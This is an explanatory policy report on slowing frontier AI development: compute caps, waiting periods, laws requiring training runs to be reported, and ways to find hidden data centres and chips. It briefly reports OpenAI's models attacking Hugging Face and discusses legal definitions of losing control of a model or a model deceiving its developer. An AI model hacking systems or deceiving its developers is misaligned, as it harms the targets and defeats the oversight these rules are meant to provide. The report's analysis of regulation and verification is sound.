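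A waiting period slows research only slightly at first, because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only a little weaker than the newest one. Full automation of AI research is therefore delayed by roughly the length of one wait. After that, progress is so fast that a model a few weeks old is much weaker than the newest one, and each slower round of research also slows the next. The total delay to superintelligence is 2.1 times the length of the wait for a 60-day wait and 2.6 times for a 14-day wait. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of delaying one pretraining run while other research continues.

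A compute cap reduces research from the day it takes effect. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean rate caps as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. They note that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers restricting the internal use of new models.

How the two compare depends on what is driving progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's 80% is too high because Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more compute for experiments. Allowing for that reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, which strengthens the case for a cap. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

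(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If Larsen and Dean's imaginary company cut its research compute from 64% to 19% of the total and kept the same labour, progress would slow to about 58% of its former speed. If AI did all the research and ran on that same compute, the cut would also reduce labour, and progress would slow to about 30% of its former speed.

All these delays are median estimates with wide uncertainty, and several of the assumptions behind them are generous. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models.

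The underlying forecast is also sensitive to its assumptions. In the AI Futures model, AI quickly becomes better at judging which research is worth doing. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI is much slower to learn whether a measured gain has real value. This moved the forecast date for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month shift is longer than any delay in the table, though the delays need not change as much as the date.

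*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) rules out a runaway loop. It measures progress by the length of task that AI can complete, and finds that halving compute growth would halve the growth in task length. If so, limiting compute would delay progress in proportion to the cut in compute growth, for as long as the limit lasted.

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's waiting period would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September. Only the compute cap comes close, and a year's delay would use up the whole American lead over China, which Amodei estimates at 6 to 12 months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, because its companies would have weaker American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. Larsen and Dean expect even a year to be too short,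 and would use it to set up something more lasting.

### When overhang cancels a delay

A rule can hold back one part of AI development while others advance, and the unused progress is called an overhang. A compute cap leaves chips that a company could quickly return to research, and a waiting period leaves finished models that it has not yet used. A limit on loss, or on training runs alone, leaves better algorithms that nobody has used in a large model. Unused algorithms are the most troublesome of these, because a rival can steal them during the slowdown.

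According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, limits on training compute lead to rapid progress later only if the limits end suddenly or someone evades them, and only if developers can return to roughly where they would have been without them.

Suppose AI normally improves by one unit a month. A rule freezes it for 12 months, but research on algorithms continues, so developers catch up with the old trend within two months of the rule ending. Level 6 arrives in month 13 instead of month 6, a delay of about seven months. Level 12 is less than two months late, and level 14 arrives when it would have without the rule. If level 14 is the dangerous one, this catch-up has cancelled the delay. It has also squeezed 14 months of change into two, which leaves regulators and safety researchers less time to study each new level.

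Larsen and colleagues accept that nearly every slowdown creates some overhang, but they think this makes a rule harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time did good. The year before the catch-up could be very valuable if governments used it to build a monitoring system. A permanent limit, or one that eases gradually, might never release the overhang. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* makes a similar case for caps that rise over time or taxes with an adjustable rate, since nobody can know in advance when a pause would be most useful.

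Larsen and colleagues would therefore combine a loss limit with restrictions on research into pretraining algorithms. Lifland likewise argues that pacing is much more effective when it also slows software progress than when it only delays training runs.

### Using several rules together

Leicht thinks many of the available mechanisms are flawed and calls limits on inputs such as compute "fairly easy to game". A company can relabel its research to get under a cap, borrow a rival's model during a waiting period, switch to reinforcement learning under a loss limit, or write a persuasive safety case. He would use input limits, safety gates and direct limits on the speed of progress, one after another.

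Combining rules makes some of these tricks less rewarding. A cap on research compute also covers reinforcement learning, so a company that had reached the loss limit could not simply move its chips to post-training. If it disguised capabilities research as product work, a waiting period would still keep it from using its newest model in that research. But more rules mean more definitions to dispute and more work for auditors, who don't yet have agreed standards for any of the rules.

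But combining the designs does not solve the problem of hidden compute. A company could use a cluster missing from its records to do unreported research, run a model still in its waiting period and carry out a training run that had failed its safety review, all at once.

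## Laws that require large training runs to be reported

A regulator can cap or delay a training run only if it knows about it. Several governments already require developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, though the purpose is not to slow development. Unlike some bills in the US Congress, these laws don't forbid any training, but the reports they require are the closest thing to an official record of who builds frontier models.

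### Four laws, two thresholds

The United States acted first, in October 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI that relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about any model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including runs they were still planning, and share the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their theoretical peak, had to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports covering plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the 10²⁶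 FLOP threshold, came out a month later.

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. According to the think tank Third Way, the Commission can apply the same duties to models below the threshold, case by case. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, so there has been little enforcement to assess.

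California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and again set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report when it releases a model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law firm Steptoe gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. Another firm, Morrison Foerster (2025), says only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. No fine appears to have become public so far.

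New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The legislature first passed a tougher version, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million for developers that spent more than $100 million on compute (Bloomberg Government, *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*). The governor then negotiated an amendment and signed it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended law copies California's thresholds and has much smaller penalties.

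| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report current and planned training, security and test results | $10,000 fine and a year in prison | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
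| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and a report at release; report incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; no known fine |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts in January 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes, so the state laws may not last.

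The American fines are tiny compared with what frontier AI costs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $110 million a day. At that rate, a $1 million fine equals 13 minutes of spending. New York also charges $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file its disclosure statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), which is less than one second of Anthropic's spending. The European penalty is much larger and could reach $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

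### What a regulator learns

California's reports contain very little about training. The report due when a model is released must give its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers also summarise their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. They do not have to disclose how much compute they used, when the run began or which data centres it ran in, so nobody could use these reports to check whether a developer had kept to a compute cap or delayed a training run.

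The report also comes late, because SB 53 requires it only when a developer makes a model available to others. A company could therefore use a new model for months in its own AI research, the stage that a waiting period would cover, without publishing anything about it. The state might learn something about this use from the quarterly summaries, but the company writes them and can choose a different schedule.

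New York will collect slightly more information. The amended text from the New York State Senate bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which covers the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. The state office that receives the statement can also require other information, which could include compute, and will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

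The European notice can arrive before training ends, and the Commission can then demand documents and test the model. But the Act covers models offered in the EU, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. Biden's order would have been the most useful of the four for a slowdown, because it required companies to report planned runs and the location of large clusters.

The first big test of incident reporting was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which California's SB 53 did not cover (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definitions are narrow. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed. A model that deceives its developer can also count, but not during a test designed to provoke deception. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or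 serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

A month after the attack came to light, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A new California bill, the Assure Act, would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

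*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step. It argues that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules, so a government should first collect evidence by trusting companies to disclose it and checking what they disclose. It also calls for California to build its capacity to evaluate models, get better information about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

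### A run that nobody reports

All four laws rely on developers to report their own training runs. If a developer does not, a regulator might find out by examining the model, or from an employee or the company that rented out the chips.

When a developer keeps its training compute secret, Epoch AI often estimates it from the released model's benchmark scores, by comparison with models whose compute has been published. When Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which draws on comparisons with other models, is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but it thinks the true number could be between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. That range includes the American threshold, so the estimate could justify questions from a regulator but would not prove a violation. The benchmark method does not work for reasoning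 models, which score higher by using more compute on each answer, and outsiders cannot test a model that the company never releases.

Employees could expose a secret training run, and SB 53 protects some who report dangers to the Attorney General. But it covers only those whose job is to deal with serious safety risks, so an engineer who just kept the cluster running might not qualify.

A cloud company knows who rents its chips, how many and for how long. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and record their names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer who used their chips to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had similar duties. The department had not finalized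 the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order a year later.

The proposal left out American customers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have included them. It would have required operators of computing clusters to identify any customer that bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, and to assess whether the customer planned to train one.

Rules that require cloud companies to report large training runs would catch a developer that rented all its chips from one company. If it rented a tenth of the chips from each of ten companies, each would see only 10²⁵ FLOP of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and a regulator would have to combine their records to see the whole run. A cloud company may also be unable to tell training from inference without looking at what the customer is doing. And many of the largest developers own their data centres, so no cloud company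 could report their runs.

### How many developers cross the line

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 entries. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they exceed it. The 33 models come from 12 developers, of which seven are American, three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI), one is French (Mistral) and one is Saudi (the oil company Aramco). Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶, and the figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

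In mid-2025, an agreement covering every developer above the European threshold would therefore have needed 12 parties, and one using the American threshold would have needed two. In the cartel model, 12 equal firms keep to an agreement only if each values next round's profit at least 92% as much as today's, compared with at least 50% for two firms.

The small group above 10²⁶ has probably grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, as a central estimate in a range of about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. If developers average almost three models each, as they did on the 10²⁵ list, 30 models would mean about 11 developers.

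In the same projection, Epoch AI expects the number of models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute to grow by only 11% a year, to 11 in 2030. A reporting threshold that rose with the largest run would therefore cover fairly few models.

But training compute may not identify all the leading developers. Stanford HAI (2026) placed six companies in the top tier of a leaderboard where people compared models' answers in March 2026: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP includes none from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Their newer models may have passed that threshold since the list ended, but an agreement based on the list would have left out two serious competitors.

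### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

A fixed threshold becomes too strict as compute gets cheaper and more ordinary models cross it. It also becomes too loose, because improved methods can keep dangerous models below it. Critics of SB 1047, whose threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP and a training cost of more than $100 million, raised both objections, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

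The simplest reason for the second problem is that better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability. Reinforcement learning makes total training compute harder to calculate, although SB 53 does count the compute used for it. Inference is a bigger gap, because a company can improve a finished model's answers by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies at once, and neither adds to training compute. A threshold based on pretraining alone would have treated OpenAI's GPT-4o and the far more capable o3 as similar.

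Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer benefits from another company's large training run, but SB 53's definition counts only the compute the developer uses for its own model and any earlier model it builds on. A company that distills frontier models could therefore approach their capabilities while staying well under 10²⁶ FLOP.

Falling prices indicate how quickly all this happens. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost under a tenth of a cent.

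Over two years, a 13-fold yearly fall compounds to 13 × 13 = 169. If the compute needed for training fell as fast, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would in two years take

10²⁶ / 169 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

This is far below even the European threshold. At the speed assumed earlier for the H100, 1,000 chips could finish the run in 17 days, whereas today's run takes 100,000 chips 29 days. Far more organisations can get 1,000 chips than 100,000, so many more developers could build such a model. This is one reason a draft treaty to ban large training runs sets a lower limit than any of these laws.

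The training compute needed for a given capability has probably not fallen that fast, because Roodman and Bye measured the price of running a finished model, which also falls when chips become cheaper or sellers compete. They found that this price drops 75-fold a year just after a capability appears but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can charge extra at first. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. If training compute fell only threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, still just above the European threshold but well below the American one.

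Once a developer publishes a model, other people can use its capabilities without repeating the training. Epoch AI finds that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A reporting law can make the first developer to reach a capability report its training run, but it doesn't apply to people who later download a model with that capability.

### Counting FLOP, dollars or abilities

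Lawmakers keep choosing compute because it is easy to calculate and a developer can estimate it before training starts. A high threshold also spares nearly every other company the paperwork. Brookings, another think tank, notes this advantage but reports the worry that companies will stay just below 10²⁶ FLOP or arrange their business to avoid the revenue limit. Staying below the compute threshold is a realistic option for a company that wants to follow the frontier at low cost, but much less attractive to one that wants to lead, since it would have to give up its largest runs.

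A law could instead base reporting on a model's measured capability, which is closer to what people fear. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, so this wouldn't work for giving notice of a planned run. Test results are also easier to dispute than a FLOP count, as Anthropic found with its biological tests. Capability works better as a second check, and the EU can use it that way because it has the power to add models below its compute threshold.

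A different paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models, as governments do in finance and insurance, instead of individual models. A company's total spending would be a natural trigger for regulation. Unlike a FLOP count, it would include inference, experiments and failed runs, and an auditor could check it against the accounts. A leading company that kept spending would stay above the limit even if better algorithms reduced the computing power it needed.

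Spending limits also become outdated. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, so $100 million was nearly a quarter of its compute budget that year. By late 2026 it was less than a day's spending. A limit of that size would eventually cover many companies far from the frontier, while a small developer using distillation might never reach it. California and New York apply their stricter duties based on revenue, which could miss a company or state project that trains the largest model in the world with investors' or public money and earns nothing from customers.

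Whichever measure a law uses, someone has to keep it up to date. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes SB 53 as designed to evolve, because California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold is simple and lets developers know in advance whether they are covered, but it is hard for outsiders to verify.

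The department can only recommend changes. An earlier draft let the Attorney General make rules, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Changing the threshold therefore requires a new law, whereas the European Commission can amend its own threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

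## Finding large data centres from outside

Reporting laws rely on developers to come forward, but governments and private researchers can also look for the data centres. In September 2026 the largest one in operation was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceXAI owns the chips there, and Anthropic is one of the users. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the electrical capacity of its computing equipment at 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

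Epoch AI followed the construction mainly through satellite images. Land clearing began in February 2025. By September the site had 121 chillers, boxes with fans on top that carry away heat, enough for about 200 megawatts. Gas turbines stood just across the state border in Mississippi. By June 2026 three kinds of evidence roughly agreed. SpaceX's stock-market filing described servers drawing about 830 megawatts, the visible cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power, and the turbines could supply about 900 megawatts. Epoch AI usually adds 14% for other computing equipment, which would raise the filing's figure to 946 megawatts.

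### Counting fans and reading permits

Three features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse in a satellite image: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Cooling is the most useful for measuring the site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

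Analysts estimate a cooling unit's capacity from its type, size and fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. They also allow for overhead heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow rate in a permit for the site, given in gallons per minute, converts to about 212 megawatts.

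Estimates based on cooling equipment can be inaccurate. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate, although in checks against other evidence the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference figure. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for Colossus 2 would mean between about 680 and 1,320 megawatts. Its analysts once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

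Permits help to fill such gaps. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often gives the number of generators and their capacity. But permits describe what a company has asked to build, which may differ from what it builds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the owner of the older Colossus 1 had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but in April 2025 photographs from an aeroplane showed 35. Substations also gave evidence of the site's power supply. The local utility had published the capacity of one new substation, 150 megawatts, and a later one looked about the same size from above. The utility's plans confirmed that it would supply another 150 megawatts.

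### From megawatts to a training run

The chips listed in SpaceX's filing add up to about 440,000, so Colossus 2 needs about 2,150 watts of IT power per chip. For a site with no published chip count, analysts work in the other direction and divide the power by the watts per chip. Each of these newer chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s, which makes the site equivalent to 1.112 million H100s. At the realistic speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each H100, the whole site would manage

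(1.112 × 10⁶) × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.45 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 2.6 days. It would take about half as long with 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. If the power estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, the 2.6 days could become anything from 1.9 to 3.6, so outsiders can be confident that the site could finish such a run within a week. They would probably not notice the run, though, because it could start and end between two satellite images.

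Inferring which chips a data centre contains is often harder than measuring its power. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered the estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 because the analysts had changed their minds about which chips were inside. The power estimate barely moved, from 199 to 197 megawatts.

The sites also grow quickly. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. It finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

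### What each method would miss

Nobody was hiding Colossus 2, and Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases before studying the images. Even so, it estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30% to 79%), and says that sites under 100 megawatts are the easiest to miss. A government checking an agreement would have to find sites whose owners wanted to conceal them.

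*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods of checking compliance. Five need no permission from the country under suspicion: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three require giving inspectors access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two depend on chips that report their location or any forbidden use. The table below covers the methods that work from outside.

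| Method | What it is likely to miss | What hiding requires |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Sites below about 10 megawatts (10,000 H100s) | Building underground or disguising the cooling |
| Thermal imaging | Sites of any size that release their heat out of view | Pumping heat into a large body of water |
| Electricity monitoring | Sites below about 10 megawatts, unless inspectors can visit likely hosts | Sharing a large user's supply or generating power in secret |
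| Customs and financial records | Sites built from small purchases or domestic chips | Shell companies, and older or locally made chips |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Projects with few, loyal staff | A small team under strict secrecy |

The 10-megawatt figure comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, though it would need eight years for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single small test, and intelligence agencies may do better.

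Infrared cameras could reveal a disguised data centre by its heat, which Wasil and colleagues consider difficult to mask, but water can absorb much of that heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines seabed data centres with the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s and concludes that they are technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Thermal detection would probably work only in very shallow or calm water. Construction would be easier to detect, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked.

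A data centre uses a lot of electricity at a steady rate day and night, which is unusual, but cryptocurrency mines and some factories do the same. A load of 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, does not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. A state could also power a data centre off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate that much. A secret data centre the size of Colossus 2 would need several such reactors.

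Hiding a data centre mainly raises the cost of construction, which is the smaller part of the total. For a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI attributes $26 billion to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. A state that paid double for the second part would raise the total by about a third. Delay could matter more than the added cost, since a site that took two extra years to build would open with outdated chips.

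### The people who know

A large project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, and any of them could reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each meant to be able to establish compliance by itself. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper treats satellite images only as a less robust supplement. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

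If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one of 200 insiders reports it that year is 87%. With 20 insiders, it is 18%. Real insiders' decisions are not independent, because a government that watches its staff can frighten all of them at once. A secret project may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

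Money can make people more willing to report what they know. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. An engineer in a state laboratory would also need a safe way to reach a foreign inspector, and probably a way out of the country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests anonymous channels, interviews with researchers and people close to them, and sting operations to catch people willing to join a covert project or rent chips to one.

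### Counting chips from the factory

A verifier could track AI chips instead of searching for buildings, since a hidden data centre needs chips that nobody has counted. Few firms can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Inspectors at a few plants could register every new chip and follow it to a declared data centre. Unlike satellite images, this would work about as well for small clusters as for large ones.

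The chips already sold are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten start from an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is more than twice the number of chips in SpaceX's filing. This is an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and nobody has shown that a large share of those chips is in one place.

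China is building its own supply chain, which a count at foreign factories would miss, but it is still small. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two suggests that Huawei's output is about 0.5% of Nvidia's. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory but get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so Huawei's output would still be about 1% of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year would raise that to only about 11%.

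A tiny share of the world's AI chip output is enough for a large training run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia, equipped with Huawei's own chips, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts that at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, but if Huawei's chips ran at the same share of their peak speed as H100s do, the site could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Any agreement that counted chips would therefore need inspectors in China's factories as well as in Taiwan's.

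American export policy may have a bigger effect on China's stock of AI chips in the next few years. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Sellers could at least record who bought the exported chips.

### Smuggling as a test

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so the extent of smuggling gives some idea of how well governments can track chips after sale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, cites six news outlets that independently reported large-scale smuggling. Together, their reports suggest that tens to hundreds of thousands of chips reached China illegally in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled a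 $120 million order for 2,400 H100s.

Prosecutors have pursued only part of this trade. Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million. WorldECR (2025), a journal on export controls, reports that Singapore charged three men with fraud after an American investigation into whether DeepSeek had got round the restrictions. The US Commerce Department then published a list of 11 warning signs for companies that sell chips.

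Customs records have revealed even less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total. At $50,000 per chip, the price in the smuggler's order, that would be about 270 chips, a tiny fraction of even the lowest estimate for 2024.

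At the upper end of that estimate, one year of smuggling would supply enough chips to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under a month, if one owner could gather 100,000 or more of them. The reports describe many buyers and resellers, so most of the chips are probably scattered. Their owners would be reluctant to declare them, because that would mean confessing to a crime. An agreement might therefore have to offer an amnesty.

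The American rules also have gaps that make smuggling unnecessary. In June 2026, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026) described a loophole through which Chinese companies may have bought chips for subsidiaries in Southeast Asia. New Commerce Department guidance let firms that had bought controlled equipment without a licence keep using it until further notice.

### Asking a chip where it is

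Location checks could let a registry of chips record where the chips are now, as well as who first bought them. A server sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometres, or about 1,000 if it travelled by optical fibre. A chip that answered a server in Singapore that quickly could not be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows down the location.

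A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot speed it up. The weak point is the secret key that proves which chip is answering. MIRI warns that current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key, and that a different device in the permitted country could then reply in the chip's place. If the owner disconnects a chip, it will not reply, so someone would have to find out whether it was broken, in storage or in a secret data centre.

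The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export. Its supporters are still urging Congress to pass it.

Knowing where chips are would not always show who is using them. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and C4ADS says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, Nvidia replied that it had visited repeatedly and found the chips where they were supposed to be. Both claims could be true, because a customer in China can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet.

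### The odds of finding a hidden site

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide. They don't estimate the probability of finding such a site.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers clusters hidden inside other large users of electricity in the United States, such as factories. It assumes that a treaty would already cover data centres and cryptocurrency mines. A cluster of 2,000 chips needs 3.3 megawatts, and fewer than a thousand sites use enough electricity for 3.3 megawatts to be under a fifth of their consumption. So even a cluster too small for satellites to pick out would have a limited number of hiding places, provided the utilities cooperated and inspectors could enter the sites.

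The paper calculates how many random inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. For example, if ten clusters were hidden among 1,000 possible hosts, inspectors would have to visit about 260 hosts, compared with 950 if there were only one cluster. A builder who spreads the work over many small sites therefore gives inspectors more chances to find one. Tips from staff or unusual electricity readings would reduce the number of inspections needed.

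The deadline is two years because work done on hidden chips goes out of date quickly, losing nearly two-thirds of its value in that time by the paper's figures. But 100,000 hidden H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run within a month, so inspectors could meet the deadline and still arrive long after the model was complete.

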